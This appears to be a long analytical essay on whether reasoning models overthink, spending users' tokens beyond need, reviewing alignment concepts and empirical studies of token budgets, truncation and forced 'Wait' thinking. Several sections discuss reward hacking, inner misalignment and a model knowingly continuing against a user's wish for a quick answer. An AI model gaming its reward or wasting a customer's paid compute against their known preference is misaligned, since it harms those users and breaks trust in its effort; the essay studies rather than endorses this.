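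Even if training could exploit a reward in this way, it may not have done so. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, applies the term reward hacking when optimization systematically shifts a model towards outputs that score well on the stand-in reward and worse on the true one. To show that budget-filling is reward hacking, a researcher would have to find that training lengthened the chains past the point where users benefit, and did so because longer chains scored better.

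#### Outer and inner alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimized to do from what it optimizes for, if anything. Outer alignment concerns the gap between the training objective and the programmers' intended goal. If the developer wanted answers that used a reasonable amount of compute but rewarded only correctness, outer alignment has failed. We can tell this from the reward and the developer's intentions, without studying the model.

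A small gap of this kind can have a large effect on behaviour. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) traces inefficient reasoning to misspecified rewards. It also proves that when two actions are equally good, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make one of them the only optimal choice. If stopping and continuing are tied, a tiny penalty on length makes stopping the only optimal choice, while a tiny accidental bonus for length would do the same for continuing.

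Inner alignment concerns models that are themselves optimizers, meaning they search possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an internally represented objective. Inner alignment fails if that objective differs from the training objective. A long chain of thought doesn't by itself show that a model is an optimizer, because behaviour alone doesn't make something an optimizer. In Hubinger and colleagues' example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without optimizing for anything.

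They also describe a training environment where pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later. A system that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes lamplight behave identically there. Similarly, a model that aims at correct answers and a model that aims at thorough checking could write identical chains as long as checks are unpenalized and harmless. Researchers could distinguish the two by setting one token allowance for many questions, because tokens used for checking could then reduce accuracy on other questions. A model that still rechecks its early answers may have learned to aim at thoroughness, or it may have a habit with no objective behind it. Researchers would have to examine its internal workings to find out which.

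#### Intent alignment

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines alignment by motive. He calls a system intent aligned if it is trying to do what its user wants, and misaligned if it isn't. Under this definition, a model that wrongly believes the user wants every possible check isn't misaligned. A model that knows the user wants a quick answer and keeps going anyway is misaligned, provided it could have stopped.

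How a model behaves after the user states a preference is therefore better evidence about misalignment than the length of its chains of thought. If it shortens its thinking on request, its earlier excess may have come from a wrong guess about what the user wanted. If it doesn't, it may be unable to. Whether the excess counts as misalignment also depends on whose wishes matter, since the customer pays the provider for the tokens and their interests may differ. It is also unclear whether a language model tries to do anything in the sense the definition requires.

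#### Goal misgeneralization

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues use the term only when the training feedback, such as a reward, was correct and the model competently pursues an unintended goal in a new setting. One of their examples closely resembles overthinking. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten worked examples in which it asked the user for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluated an expression. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. Its behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

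Rechecking 2 plus 3 looks similar, but the definition doesn't fit a model trained on an outcome reward if the developer also cares about compute use. In that case the reward omitted part of the intended goal, so the specification was at fault. If the developer cares only about accuracy, harmless rechecking is consistent with the intended goal. The definition would fit if developers trained a model with an appropriate penalty on tokens, but only on hard problems where a dozen checks were worth the extra tokens, and the model then ran a dozen checks on easy questions it could have answered directly.

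Shah and colleagues built a simple game with the same structure. An agent earns points for collecting apples and loses points when monsters hit it, and it can collect shields for protection. They trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present. In longer episodes, it kept collecting shields instead of apples after the monsters were gone. Training on episodes of 100 steps fixed this because the agent experienced periods without monsters. If a model overthinks for a similar reason, adding easy questions to its training should help, provided the reward penalizes unnecessary checks. A developer could also make both mistakes at once by omitting that penalty and training only on hard problems. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that misspecification and misgeneralization can occur together.

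### Whether a limit is permission to spend

A defender of the free-resource view can reply that the deployer has in effect already set a price, because a token limit makes tokens free up to the limit and infinitely expensive beyond it. If she thought 32,000 tokens were too many, she could have set the limit at 8,000. On this view, she consented to the model using all 32,000 when she chose the higher limit.

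In some cases this is right. Someone who runs a model overnight on an otherwise idle computer loses little if the model uses its whole allowance. Someone who tells the model to use its entire budget on a proof has agreed to the expense. But a customer billed by the token faces a price well above zero even below the limit. The limit and the reward together set the schedule for the model, but the customer may not have accepted the same terms.

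A single limit also has to cover the hardest question. Suppose a deployer has 100 questions. The model needs 500 tokens for each of 90 easy ones and 20,000 for each of 10 hard ones, but she can't tell in advance which are which, so she sets the limit at 20,000 tokens per question. If the model uses only what it needs, it generates 245,000 tokens, which cost $2.45 at $10 per million. If it uses the full limit on every question, it generates 2 million tokens, which cost $20. With a limit of 500, the model couldn't answer the hard questions. She set the limit at 20,000 because of those ten, which doesn't show that she wanted to spend as much on each of the other ninety.

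People don't usually treat a limit as a target. An employee who may spend up to $200 a night on a hotel doesn't take this as an instruction to find a $200 room. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain such understandings as implied terms. Their example is a worker whose contract pays her for each box she carries across a room. If a vase appears in her path, she walks around it, even though the contract doesn't mention vases. Law, custom and her reputation supply the missing term. A robot that earns a reward for each box and no penalty for breakage will ignore the vase. A token budget usually carries the implied term that the model should use what the task needs. Anthropic's documentation fits this reading, since it allows for tokens to go unspent.

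Implied terms depend on the circumstances. If the boxes contain equipment that doctors urgently need for trauma patients, people may not care about the vase. A user with a lot at stake may likewise want the model to use every token that could help. Treating the limit as a ceiling is therefore a sensible default that users can override, and it still allows long thinking.

Consent is also weaker when buyers can't judge what they are buying. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, call reasoning effort a credence good, meaning that buyers can't easily tell how much they needed even after seeing the result. A success at high effort doesn't show whether low effort would have been enough. On tasks that a model solved at every effort level, they found that the highest-effort runs cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest-effort ones. They conclude that effort behaves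 more like "a fixed multiplier on computation" than an upper limit that the model adjusts to the task. A customer who selects high effort for hard tasks may therefore unintentionally pay more for easy ones too.

The defender can still say the model isn't to blame, because nobody put the implied term into its reward. That is a good defence of the box-moving robot, which can't know what people expect. It is less convincing for a language model, which has learned from a vast amount of human writing and can probably explain what a spending limit is for. But an outcome reward gives the model no incentive to apply that knowledge to its own use of tokens.

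## Measurements of how much of an allowed budget models use

If models use whatever they are allowed, they should think longer when the limit is higher. Researchers can test this by giving a model the same questions under several token limits and counting the reasoning tokens it generates each time. Testing only one limit is much less informative, because a model will reach any limit below its usual reasoning length on almost every question, whether or not it tends to fill budgets.

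### Raising the ceiling

The most direct test comes from Obada Kraishan's study of bias, *The Long Road to the Same Answer*. Models respond to 30 short descriptions of managerial decisions by choosing a point on a numbered scale. Kraishan ran four reasoning models with requested ceilings of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 thinking tokens, sampled each condition ten times, and logged the reasoning tokens used in each call. The study made 12,350 calls, including those to three non-reasoning models for comparison. The table gives the average number of reasoning tokens per call.

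| Model | Ceiling 0 | Ceiling 1,024 | Ceiling 4,096 | Ceiling 8,192 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,188 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 | 1,074 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

No model came close to using 8,192 tokens on average. Claude used 43% of the lowest positive ceiling and less than 8% of the highest. Raising the ceiling eightfold lengthened its thinking by 42%, and part of that increase may come from a few long chains that the lowest ceiling cut short.

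The results for the other three models are harder to interpret because those models never received the requested number as a limit. Kraishan sent every call through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models. Anthropic's models accept a token ceiling directly, but OpenAI's accept only an effort level, so the gateway converts the number into one, and all three positive ceilings produced the same amount of thinking. GPT-5.1's flat results therefore don't show what it would do with a larger budget.

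Nothing enforced the token limit for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. At the 1,024 setting, 79% of R1's calls and 52% of Qwen3's exceeded it, and both models kept thinking even when asked not to think at all. Their results are still informative because, at the highest setting, both models stopped on their own after using less than a fifth of the tokens allowed.

Gateways can also convert effort levels into token budgets. According to DigitalOcean's *How to Use Reasoning with the Chat Completions and Responses API*, when a customer picks an effort level for an Anthropic model without giving a token figure, the gateway sets the thinking budget to a fixed share of the output limit, from 20% at low effort to 95% at max. Raising the output limit then raises the thinking budget, even at the same effort level. Experimenters who compare settings without logging how many tokens the model actually uses could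 easily miss such conversions.

On the search task in *TimeStampEval* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved much like Claude, typically generating 600 to 850 reasoning tokens at budgets from 1,000 to 20,000. *TimeStampEval* suggests that the model converges on an optimal length, but a stable length isn't necessarily optimal, since a model that wasted 300 tokens on every question would look just as stable.

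Models that think for much longer can also leave most of a large limit unused. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3.6 Plus, with a limit of 256,000 tokens. Their averages ranged from 4,844 to 18,099 tokens, or about 2% to 7% of the limit, although a few runs could still have reached it.

Models don't always use their full thinking budget on their own, so researchers who want a model to use a set number of thinking tokens sometimes have to force it. *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (2025) guarantees a minimum by inserting "Wait" when a model hasn't yet reached it.

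These results are evidence against the literal claim that models use all the compute they are given, but only weak evidence against the free-resource view, which doesn't imply anything about what a model does once it has settled on an answer. Kraishan's questions ask for a judgement on a scale, so there may have been little left to work out by thinking longer.

### Asking for a length in the prompt

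A deployer can also state a token target in the prompt without enforcing it. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, did this with two Qwen3 models, asking them to keep their thinking under 256, 512 or 1,024 tokens while they solved grade-school math problems from GSM8K.

| Target | Qwen3-8B: tokens used | Qwen3-8B: accuracy | Qwen3-30B-A3B: tokens used | Qwen3-30B-A3B: accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
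| 256 | 433 | 92.0% | 397 | 97.3% |
| 512 | 667 | 90.0% | 479 | 94.0% |
| 1,024 | 735 | 89.3% | 565 | 96.7% |

Both models overshot the smallest target and undershot the largest. At a target of 256, Qwen3-8B went over on 82.5% of problems. At 1,024, it went over on only 15.7% and didn't pad its reasoning to reach the target. Verma attributes the small differences in accuracy to random variation between runs.

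Verma concludes that the length of the thinking converges towards a value determined by the problem. The problem can't be the only factor, because the two models used different amounts on the same benchmark, and quadrupling the target lengthened Qwen3-8B's thinking by 70%. The target seems to have had a weak effect on length.

It can also be hard to make a model think longer. *Benchmarking the Thinking Mode of Multimodal Large Language Models in Clinical Tasks* (2025) found that Seed1.5-VL used few thinking tokens when writing captions, while Gemini 2.5 Flash used many. When told to think carefully and not to ignore details, Seed1.5-VL still averaged only 141.6 thinking tokens.

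### What the length depends on

*Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) measures how the number of reasoning tokens GPT-5.2 uses changes with the size of a problem. On some tasks, such as deciding which of two symbols is more common in a list, the number grew in proportion to the length of the list. The paper proves that such tasks need at least that rate of growth. On others, such as finding the largest item, the model could answer almost perfectly without reasoning, and its token use didn't grow with the list.

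Token use also varies by model. On two of the tasks that need reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens for inputs of about 100 items. *PotARCin* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 used about as many tokens as its Gemini and GPT competitors on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles, but roughly twice as many on a related set. Claude's slowest runs took up to an hour for one part of the test.

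Stronger models don't necessarily think more. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested ten models at medium effort on spatial puzzles based on interactive CAPTCHAs. Models with higher success rates tended to use fewer thinking tokens per attempt (correlation −0.75). The paper suggests these models may be better at directing their thinking to the tasks that need it.

On easy tasks, models seem to have a usual output length that depends on the model and the kind of task. This length is often far below the allowed budget, and the budget has little effect unless it is lower than the usual length.

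### From token ceilings to effort settings

The move from token budgets to effort levels is recent. In January 2026, AWS still told customers in its documentation to set a maximum number of thinking tokens whenever they turned on Claude's thinking mode. According to AWS, newer Claude models, including Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, return an error if a request sets this maximum. Google's interface has both a token budget and a thinking level, according to LLM-Rosetta's *Provider Reasoning Behavior*.

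Anthropic calls Claude's effort setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget." The remaining hard limit is on total output, which includes both the thinking and the answer. When Claude uses tools, this limit applies to each request separately, so it doesn't cap output for the whole task.

An effort level also differs from a cap that only stops generation. Anthropic explains that the effort value becomes part of the prompt, so the model can respond to it. Claude skips thinking on simple tasks at low effort, but at max effort it always thinks, "with no constraints on thinking depth." A customer who chooses max has therefore asked for long thinking much more clearly than one who only sets a high cap.

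Researchers disagree about what the effort setting does. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) compared high and low effort in two models and found almost no difference in length on arithmetic. The differences were larger on logic problems, but still small compared with the differences between tasks, some of which used about ten times as many tokens as others. The paper concludes that effort acts mainly as an upper limit, while training determines how the model spreads its tokens across questions. Sun, Kwon and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite, that effort multiplies a model's computation instead of capping it. Neither description seems to fit every model.

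Anthropic warns that at high effort and above, Claude may think extensively and is more likely to reach its output limit. It advises customers whose responses are cut off to raise the limit if those responses needed the reasoning and to lower the effort if they didn't.

### When models reach the ceiling

Some models use their entire token budget on hard problems. In *Token Budget Saturation*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) gave 200 problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, to a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They set a limit of 10,000 tokens.

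The model stopped by itself in 56.5% of the runs, after about 4,100 tokens on average, and 96.5% of its answers in those runs were right. In the other 43.5%, it reached the 10,000-token ceiling before finishing, and only 11.5% of its answers were right. These runs used about two thirds of all the tokens. The model reached the ceiling on 41 of the 59 problems in the hardest third.

The free-resource view predicts this for a model that remains in doubt, but the model could also be stuck in a loop. Oladri and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models trained on R1's outputs get stuck in endless repetition much more often than R1 itself does. Repeating the same lines can't improve the answer, so a loop is a malfunction rather than a sensible use of free tokens. The accuracy figures don't separate loops from chains that were still making progress.

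Oladri and colleagues describe the unfinished runs as never converging regardless of budget, but they didn't test a ceiling above 10,000 tokens, so some of these runs might have finished with 20,000.

A ceiling can also be so low that the model reaches it on easy problems. Verma gave Qwen3-8B a hard cap of 256 tokens for its thinking and answer combined, again on GSM8K. The thinking used all 256 tokens on every problem, which left no room for an answer, and accuracy fell to 8.4%. The same model had averaged 433 thinking tokens even when the prompt asked for 256, so the cap was below the usual length of its thinking. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) also describes Qwen3 models that often ran out of tokens before answering, because they had the same limit with thinking on as with it off.

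An experimenter can raise the token limit to test whether a model fills its budget or only needed more room. A model that needed more room will finish with tokens unused once the limit is high enough, while a model that fills its budget will keep using the extra tokens at each new limit. A model stuck in a loop will also keep using them, so the experimenter has to read the chains of thought as well.

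### Less thinking on the hardest puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Thinking* that models can think less as problems become harder, even with plenty of tokens left. Their best-known test is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the solution's length.

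As the puzzles grew, the models used more thinking tokens and made more mistakes. Near the point where their accuracy fell to zero, they began to use fewer tokens. The drop was steepest in OpenAI's o3-mini and mildest in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude and DeepSeek-R1 were allowed up to 64,000 tokens but mostly used far fewer.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the experiment exaggerated the models' failures. Some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of people have to cross a river by boat without breaking a rule about who may be left with whom, which is impossible for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. It makes sense for a model to stop early on an impossible puzzle.

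Lawsen argued that the models had the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi but cut their answers short rather than write out hundreds of moves. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long." When he asked for a program to print the solution for 15 disks, several models did very well in under 5,000 tokens, although he notes that he ran too few trials for a firm result.

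In reply, Shojaee and colleagues limited River Crossing to fewer than six pairs and pointed out that models already failed with three, which can be solved in 11 moves. On the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the first wrong move came after about 40 of the required 255 moves. Saving space would not require an illegal move so early.

The token limit doesn't explain the failures. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, the answer for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens, and 64,000 tokens are enough for at least 12 disks. He acknowledges that most models failed with far fewer disks and suggests that they misjudge how many tokens they have left.

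In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, so that no single answer had to be long. The number of tokens per request still rose while the model could solve the puzzle and fell once it couldn't. An aversion to long answers is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation for the fall, at least for this model.

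The decline also depends on the set-up. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of the model work on the puzzle in dialogue, token use stayed high on puzzles the copies couldn't solve, and the copies often moved disks back and forth indefinitely. On solvable versions of River Crossing, the model used the most tokens with four or five pairs and a boat for three. It solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat for four without much effort, so a puzzle's size doesn't reliably predict how much thinking it takes.

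The decline fits the free-resource view only if more thinking had no chance of helping. This is somewhat plausible, because Shojaee and colleagues found that models failed at about the same point even when the prompt gave them the algorithm for solving the puzzle. But if even a small chance of success remained, a model that maximized an accuracy-only reward would have kept trying.

Most of the evidence on hard problems comes from models that are now old or small. Kraishan and Verma varied the requested length only on short decisions and grade-school mathematics, and Oladri and colleagues tested a single small model. *TuringSpace* varied the effort level rather than a token ceiling. None of these experiments tested one of the newest models on hard problems under several token ceilings.

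An experimenter could still run this test on the newest Claude models by holding effort fixed and raising the limit on total output. If the model kept using most of each new limit on problems it hadn't solved, without falling into loops, the claim that models spend all the compute they are allowed would be literally true for hard problems. If its use levelled off while the problems remained unsolved, something other than the limit would be making it stop.

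## Measurements of whether the extra thinking produces more correct answers

Models often stop well short of their limits, but they may still think longer than they need to. Treating compute as free can justify extra thinking that is harmless or might catch a mistake, but not thinking that loses more correct answers than it gains.

### Cutting chains of thought short

Zhai and colleagues collected 2,520 chains of thought from four reasoning models and kept the 1,880 that ended in a correct answer. The problems came from GSM8K and from MATH-500, a set of competition problems graded from Level 1 to Level 5. They split each chain into steps, mostly at paragraph breaks and before words such as "wait" and "therefore". They then cut each chain at successive points, starting after the first step, and made the model answer immediately at each cut, using at most 64 tokens.

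If the model first answers correctly after k of a chain's N steps, the chain's redundancy is 1 − k/N. A 20-step chain is 75% redundant if the model first answers correctly after step 5. Zhai and colleagues also gave the same partial chains to another model, gpt-4o-mini, which answers without a separate thinking phase. The table shows average redundancy.

| Model | GSM8K: model itself | GSM8K: outside reader | MATH-500: model itself | MATH-500: outside reader | MATH-500 Level 5: model itself |
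| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.8% | 58.1% | 69.0% | 58.2% | 58.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 92.5% | 59.7% | 91.0% | 60.2% | 84.7% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 67.5% | 34.1% | 61.3% | 52.0% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 90.6% | 33.5% | 90.9% | 31.0% | 82.6% |

Between 61% and 93% of the steps were redundant for the models themselves, and between 31% and 60% for the outside reader. In six of the eight model-benchmark combinations, the model could answer at least half of the problems after a single step. But on Level 5 problems, DeepSeek-R1 needed 19 steps on average and Qwen3 about 30.

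The first step of a chain often does little more than restate the problem. A model that answers correctly after that step could probably have answered correctly with no thinking, but Zhai and colleagues didn't test cutting the chain before the first step. Their measure shows when the model can produce the right answer, which may be well before the chain has worked it out. In one problem about seating people around a circular table, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 141 steps. The first only set up the calculation, but the model could already answer correctly after it, so the measure counts the other 140 as redundant, including the steps that did the calculation.

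Other chains contain clearly unnecessary steps. One problem asks for a + b when the domain of log x² is x < a or x > b. DeepSeek-R1's first step established that x can be anything except 0, which makes a + b = 0. It then wrote 85 more steps, rederiving the result in a dozen ways and discussing whether "log" meant the natural logarithm. On a base-conversion problem, by contrast, it needed all 45 of its steps.

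Zhai and colleagues also deleted single steps from the middle of finished chains. Fewer than 1% of the deletions on MATH-500 changed the answer, and about 4% did on GSM8K. But steps that can be deleted individually can't necessarily all be skipped. If a chain derives a result twice, it still needs one of the two derivations. The end of a chain also tends to reveal the answer. For QwQ-32B, the last 5% was always enough to recover it.

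Zhai and colleagues kept only chains that ended in a correct answer, which limits what the study can show. They excluded any chain in which the model found the right answer and then abandoned it for a wrong one, so the study can detect thinking that changed nothing but not thinking that did harm. It also leaves out the problems on which the model failed and might have needed more thinking.

### Checks that look useless only in hindsight

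A researcher with the answer key can see that a model was already right after one step, but the model has to decide whether to keep thinking without knowing if its first answer is right.

A larger study, *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested six open models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters on 963 questions from AIME, MATH-500, GPQA (graduate-level multiple-choice science questions) and a programming benchmark. Each model produced 16 chains per question, and the researchers kept the failed ones. They cut the chains roughly every 256 tokens, starting before the first token, and sampled 16 answers at each cut.

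On average, the models generated 64.3% of their thinking tokens after accuracy had reached its highest measured level. But accuracy was 36% with no thinking and 72% at the end of the full chains. The true benefit of thinking may be larger, because the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning and the models could do some of it in their answers, which could be up to 4,096 tokens long.

On MATH-500, accuracy averaged 69% with no thinking and 95% with full thinking, so thinking adds about 26 correct answers per 100 problems. On most of the other problems, a truncation study would show that the model needed little or none of its chain. If the model can't tell which problems need thinking, it earns more reward by thinking about all of them.

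Guan and colleagues then used the answer key to calculate the best accuracy that various stopping rules could reach. The simplest rule chooses between no thinking and full thinking for each question. Even with perfect choices, it reaches only about 73%, less than one point above thinking fully every time. So there are very few questions on which these models would do better without thinking.

More flexible rules could save far more tokens. A rule that sets the best token cap for each question could match the accuracy of full thinking with 35% of the tokens, and one that picks the best stopping point for each chain could match it with 14%. Guan and colleagues also tested three published methods, one for each kind of rule, that have to decide without the answer key. All three fell short of these ideals.

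Using a simple rule to stop a model's reasoning early can make it much less accurate. Zhai and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as two steps in a row mentioned the same final number. This removed 68% of the words but cut accuracy on MATH-500 from 72.5% to 32.5%, because the model often repeats an intermediate figure before it finishes the calculation.

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) tried a more sensible stopping rule in *Thinking Past the Answer*, using models that answer questions about images. They asked the model for an answer after every step and stopped its reasoning once the answer had stayed the same for a set number of steps.

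| Stopping rule | Accuracy | Average steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Let the model finish | 66.5% | 17.2 |
| Same answer for 5 steps | 64.3% | 8.9 |
| Same answer for 2 steps | 63.2% | 5.1 |

The models earned more reward by finishing than they would have under either rule. On the free-resource view, the extra steps can count as justified checking. But the result also supports the specification-gap view, because a user might reasonably prefer the five-step rule, which loses about two points of accuracy and saves almost half the steps.

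### Right answers that get lost

Caldarella and colleagues distinguish verbose overthinking, where a model keeps reasoning after reaching the right answer and still ends with it, from harmful overthinking, where the model goes on to end with a wrong answer. To measure the harm, they compared each model's normal accuracy with the accuracy it would have if it always stopped at the first step where a forced answer was correct. The table gives their results for two language models.

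| Model and benchmark | No thinking | Full thinking | Stopped at first right answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% |

The gains in the last column range from 20 to 33 percentage points. (The abstract lists the largest gain as 21%, meaning percentage points, but several gains in the paper are larger.) On the image questions, the average gain was nearly 10 points.

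These gains can't be negative, because under the ideal rule a question counts as correct if the model was right at any cut or at the end. The gain is therefore the share of questions on which the model gave a right answer at some cut and a wrong one at the end. It doesn't subtract the wrong answers that further thinking corrected. Full thinking still beat no thinking by 19 to 33 points in all four rows.

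Being right at least once is also easy when there are many cuts. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of answering correctly each time its reasoning is cut. If the attempts are independent, it has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of being right at least once in 30 cuts. Cuts along one chain are far from independent, but Qwen3's chains on AIME averaged more than 370 steps, which leaves room for far more than 30 cuts. The model had probably never settled on some of the "lost" answers.

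Caldarella and colleagues reply to part of this by pointing out that the harmful share was 11% for multiple-choice questions and 24% for questions with open answers. If random guessing explained the losses, they should be more common on multiple-choice questions, where a guess is more likely to be right. The result is good evidence against blind guessing among the options, but it doesn't rule out a model that switches between a few plausible answers, one of which is right.

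A stricter measure gives much smaller losses on AIME. Guan and colleagues compared accuracy at the end of the chain with accuracy at the cut where the largest share of the 16 answers was right. From that cut to the end, accuracy fell by an average of 4.9 points across the three most recent years of AIME, and by 1.5 and 2.5 points for the two Qwen3 models. The studies used different question sets and settings, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but much of the gap probably comes from requiring a lasting improvement rather than a single right answer.

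Across all four benchmarks, accuracy fell by an average of 9.0 points from the best cut to the end of the chain. This figure also overstates the harm, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be inflated by luck. Suppose the true accuracy is 50% throughout a chain. With 16 answers per cut, each measurement has a standard deviation of 12.5 points, so the highest of 30 independent measurements would be around 75%, and accuracy would appear to fall by about 25 points even though it had not changed.

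Guan and colleagues measured an average fall of 11.1 points with 4 answers per cut, 9.9 with 8, 9.3 with 12, and 9.0 with 16. The estimate was still shrinking at 16, and they don't claim it had reached its true value. Luck from sampling so few answers has the most effect when accuracy is near 50% and the least when it is near 100%, which may help explain why the measured fall was 17 points on GPQA but under 2 on MATH-500.

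Their calculation with one token cap per question gives a more cautious estimate. The same cap applies to all 16 chains, so it can't be chosen to fit a lucky measurement in just one of them. The best caps raise accuracy to about 76%, roughly 4 points above full thinking. The true loss from full thinking could be higher, since chains for the same question may go wrong at different points, or lower, since the calculation still uses the answer key.

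Some losses are clearly real. Caldarella and colleagues describe a food-web question in which the model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared, then changed its answer to herring, even though its own explanation said that herring would increase. In another case, a model counted six missing bricks in a picture, then read the right-hand side differently and changed its answer to five. The researchers used another model to classify 4,842 losses on image questions. Most involved faulty logic or a misreading of the image, and arithmetic mistakes were never the most common cause.

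On image questions, thinking also did less to offset these losses. ThinkLite-VL scored 75.7% on one benchmark without thinking and 75.1% with it. Thinking raised VL-Rethinker's score from 82.4% to 83.6% on a set of diagram questions. Even if tokens are free in such cases, a reward based only on accuracy gives the model little or no reason to use them.

### Forcing a model to keep thinking

Some researchers test longer thinking by inserting "Wait" each time a model would otherwise end its chain of thought. This method produced several of the 2025 results on inverse scaling, in which accuracy falls as a model uses more compute.

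*Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) applied it to three small models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. In one test, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average chain grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% as the researchers lengthened the chains to almost 16,000. Accuracy rose and fell in the same way across three mathematics benchmarks.

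They suggest that forced thinking makes the model's answers more varied, and illustrate this with answers that lie along a line. Let d be the distance between the centre of the model's answers and the right answer, and let S be the variance of its answers plus the variance of the reward, which is highest at the right answer and tapers off on both sides. The expected reward is then

1/√(2πS) · exp(−d²/2S).

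This is highest when S = d². If the model's answers centre on the wrong value, some extra variety helps because more of them land near the right one. If they already centre on the right value, d = 0 and any extra variety hurts. Answers to mathematics problems don't lie along a line, so the formula is only an analogy. But Ghosal and colleagues repeatedly asked one of the models for its answer, and found that the answers did become more varied as they added more "Wait"s.

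They also found that splitting the same token budget among several independent chains and taking the most common answer gave up to 22% higher accuracy than one long chain at 16,000 tokens. An early mistake can affect everything after it in the same chain, but it doesn't carry over to the others. A deployer with spare compute therefore has good reason to use it, though not necessarily to make one chain longer.

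*When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on two models with 32 billion parameters. The researchers set budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens, added "Wait" to keep the models reasoning, and cut them off at the limit. On 60 AIME problems, the accuracy of their R1 model changed as follows.

| Budget | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 500 | 28.2% |
| 2,000 | 37.8% |
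| 4,000 | 46.5% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% |

Doubling the budget from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens raised accuracy by about one point. On MATH-500, the best budget ranged from about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems to 7,500 for the hardest.

Zhou and colleagues also tracked how answers changed between budgets. They report that from about 7,000 tokens, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and they take this as the point where longer thinking becomes harmful on average. This conflicts with their accuracy figures, which kept rising until 12,000 tokens. On a fixed set of problems, accuracy can rise only if more answers change from wrong to right than the reverse.

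The counts also conflict with their description. Zhou and colleagues say that each one covers all the changes from a given budget up to 16,000 tokens. A higher starting budget leaves fewer changes to include, so the counts can't grow as it rises. Yet the number of harmful changes grows from 31 at 1,000 tokens to 83 at 16,000. Until someone resolves this contradiction, the 7,000-token threshold isn't reliable.

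The fall after 12,000 tokens is also tiny, about half a problem out of 60. The GPQA results are somewhat more convincing, because accuracy fell from a peak of 55.6% with 10,000 tokens to 53.1% with 16,000, a loss of about five questions out of 198.

Zhou and colleagues read 80 of the chains that lost a right answer. In 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered the answer and rejected it. In one combinatorics problem, it had the right answer, 220, at 4,000 tokens. By 8,000, it had decided it might have counted some cases twice, and it changed the answer to 198. In another 16 chains, it made a mistake while trying a second method, and in 10 its output became repetitive or unfocused.

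These losses are hard to attribute to the model's own stopping habits, because it had tried to stop. The inserted "Wait" may also hint that something is wrong and so encourage a model to abandon a good answer. The experiments do show that using a whole budget in one chain can lower accuracy. For the models in these studies, stopping early sometimes earned the most reward, even with no penalty for using more tokens.

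### Long chains and hard questions

Zhou and colleagues tried to answer the objection about forcing by looking at 312 chains in which R1 wrote more than 8,000 tokens without being forced to. Accuracy fell with length in these chains too. Among all the chains R1 ended by itself, it answered correctly in 72% of those under 4,000 tokens and 45% of those over 12,000.

But harder questions also tend to produce longer chains. If a model gets 90% of easy questions right in 2,000 tokens and 40% of hard ones right in 12,000, its long chains will be less accurate even if every token helped. Zhou and colleagues report that the long chains came mostly from harder problems, and they suggest that the model writes more when it is uncertain. Chains in which the model explicitly reconsidered an answer were also less accurate than those in which it didn't, but a model has more to reconsider when the question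 is hard.

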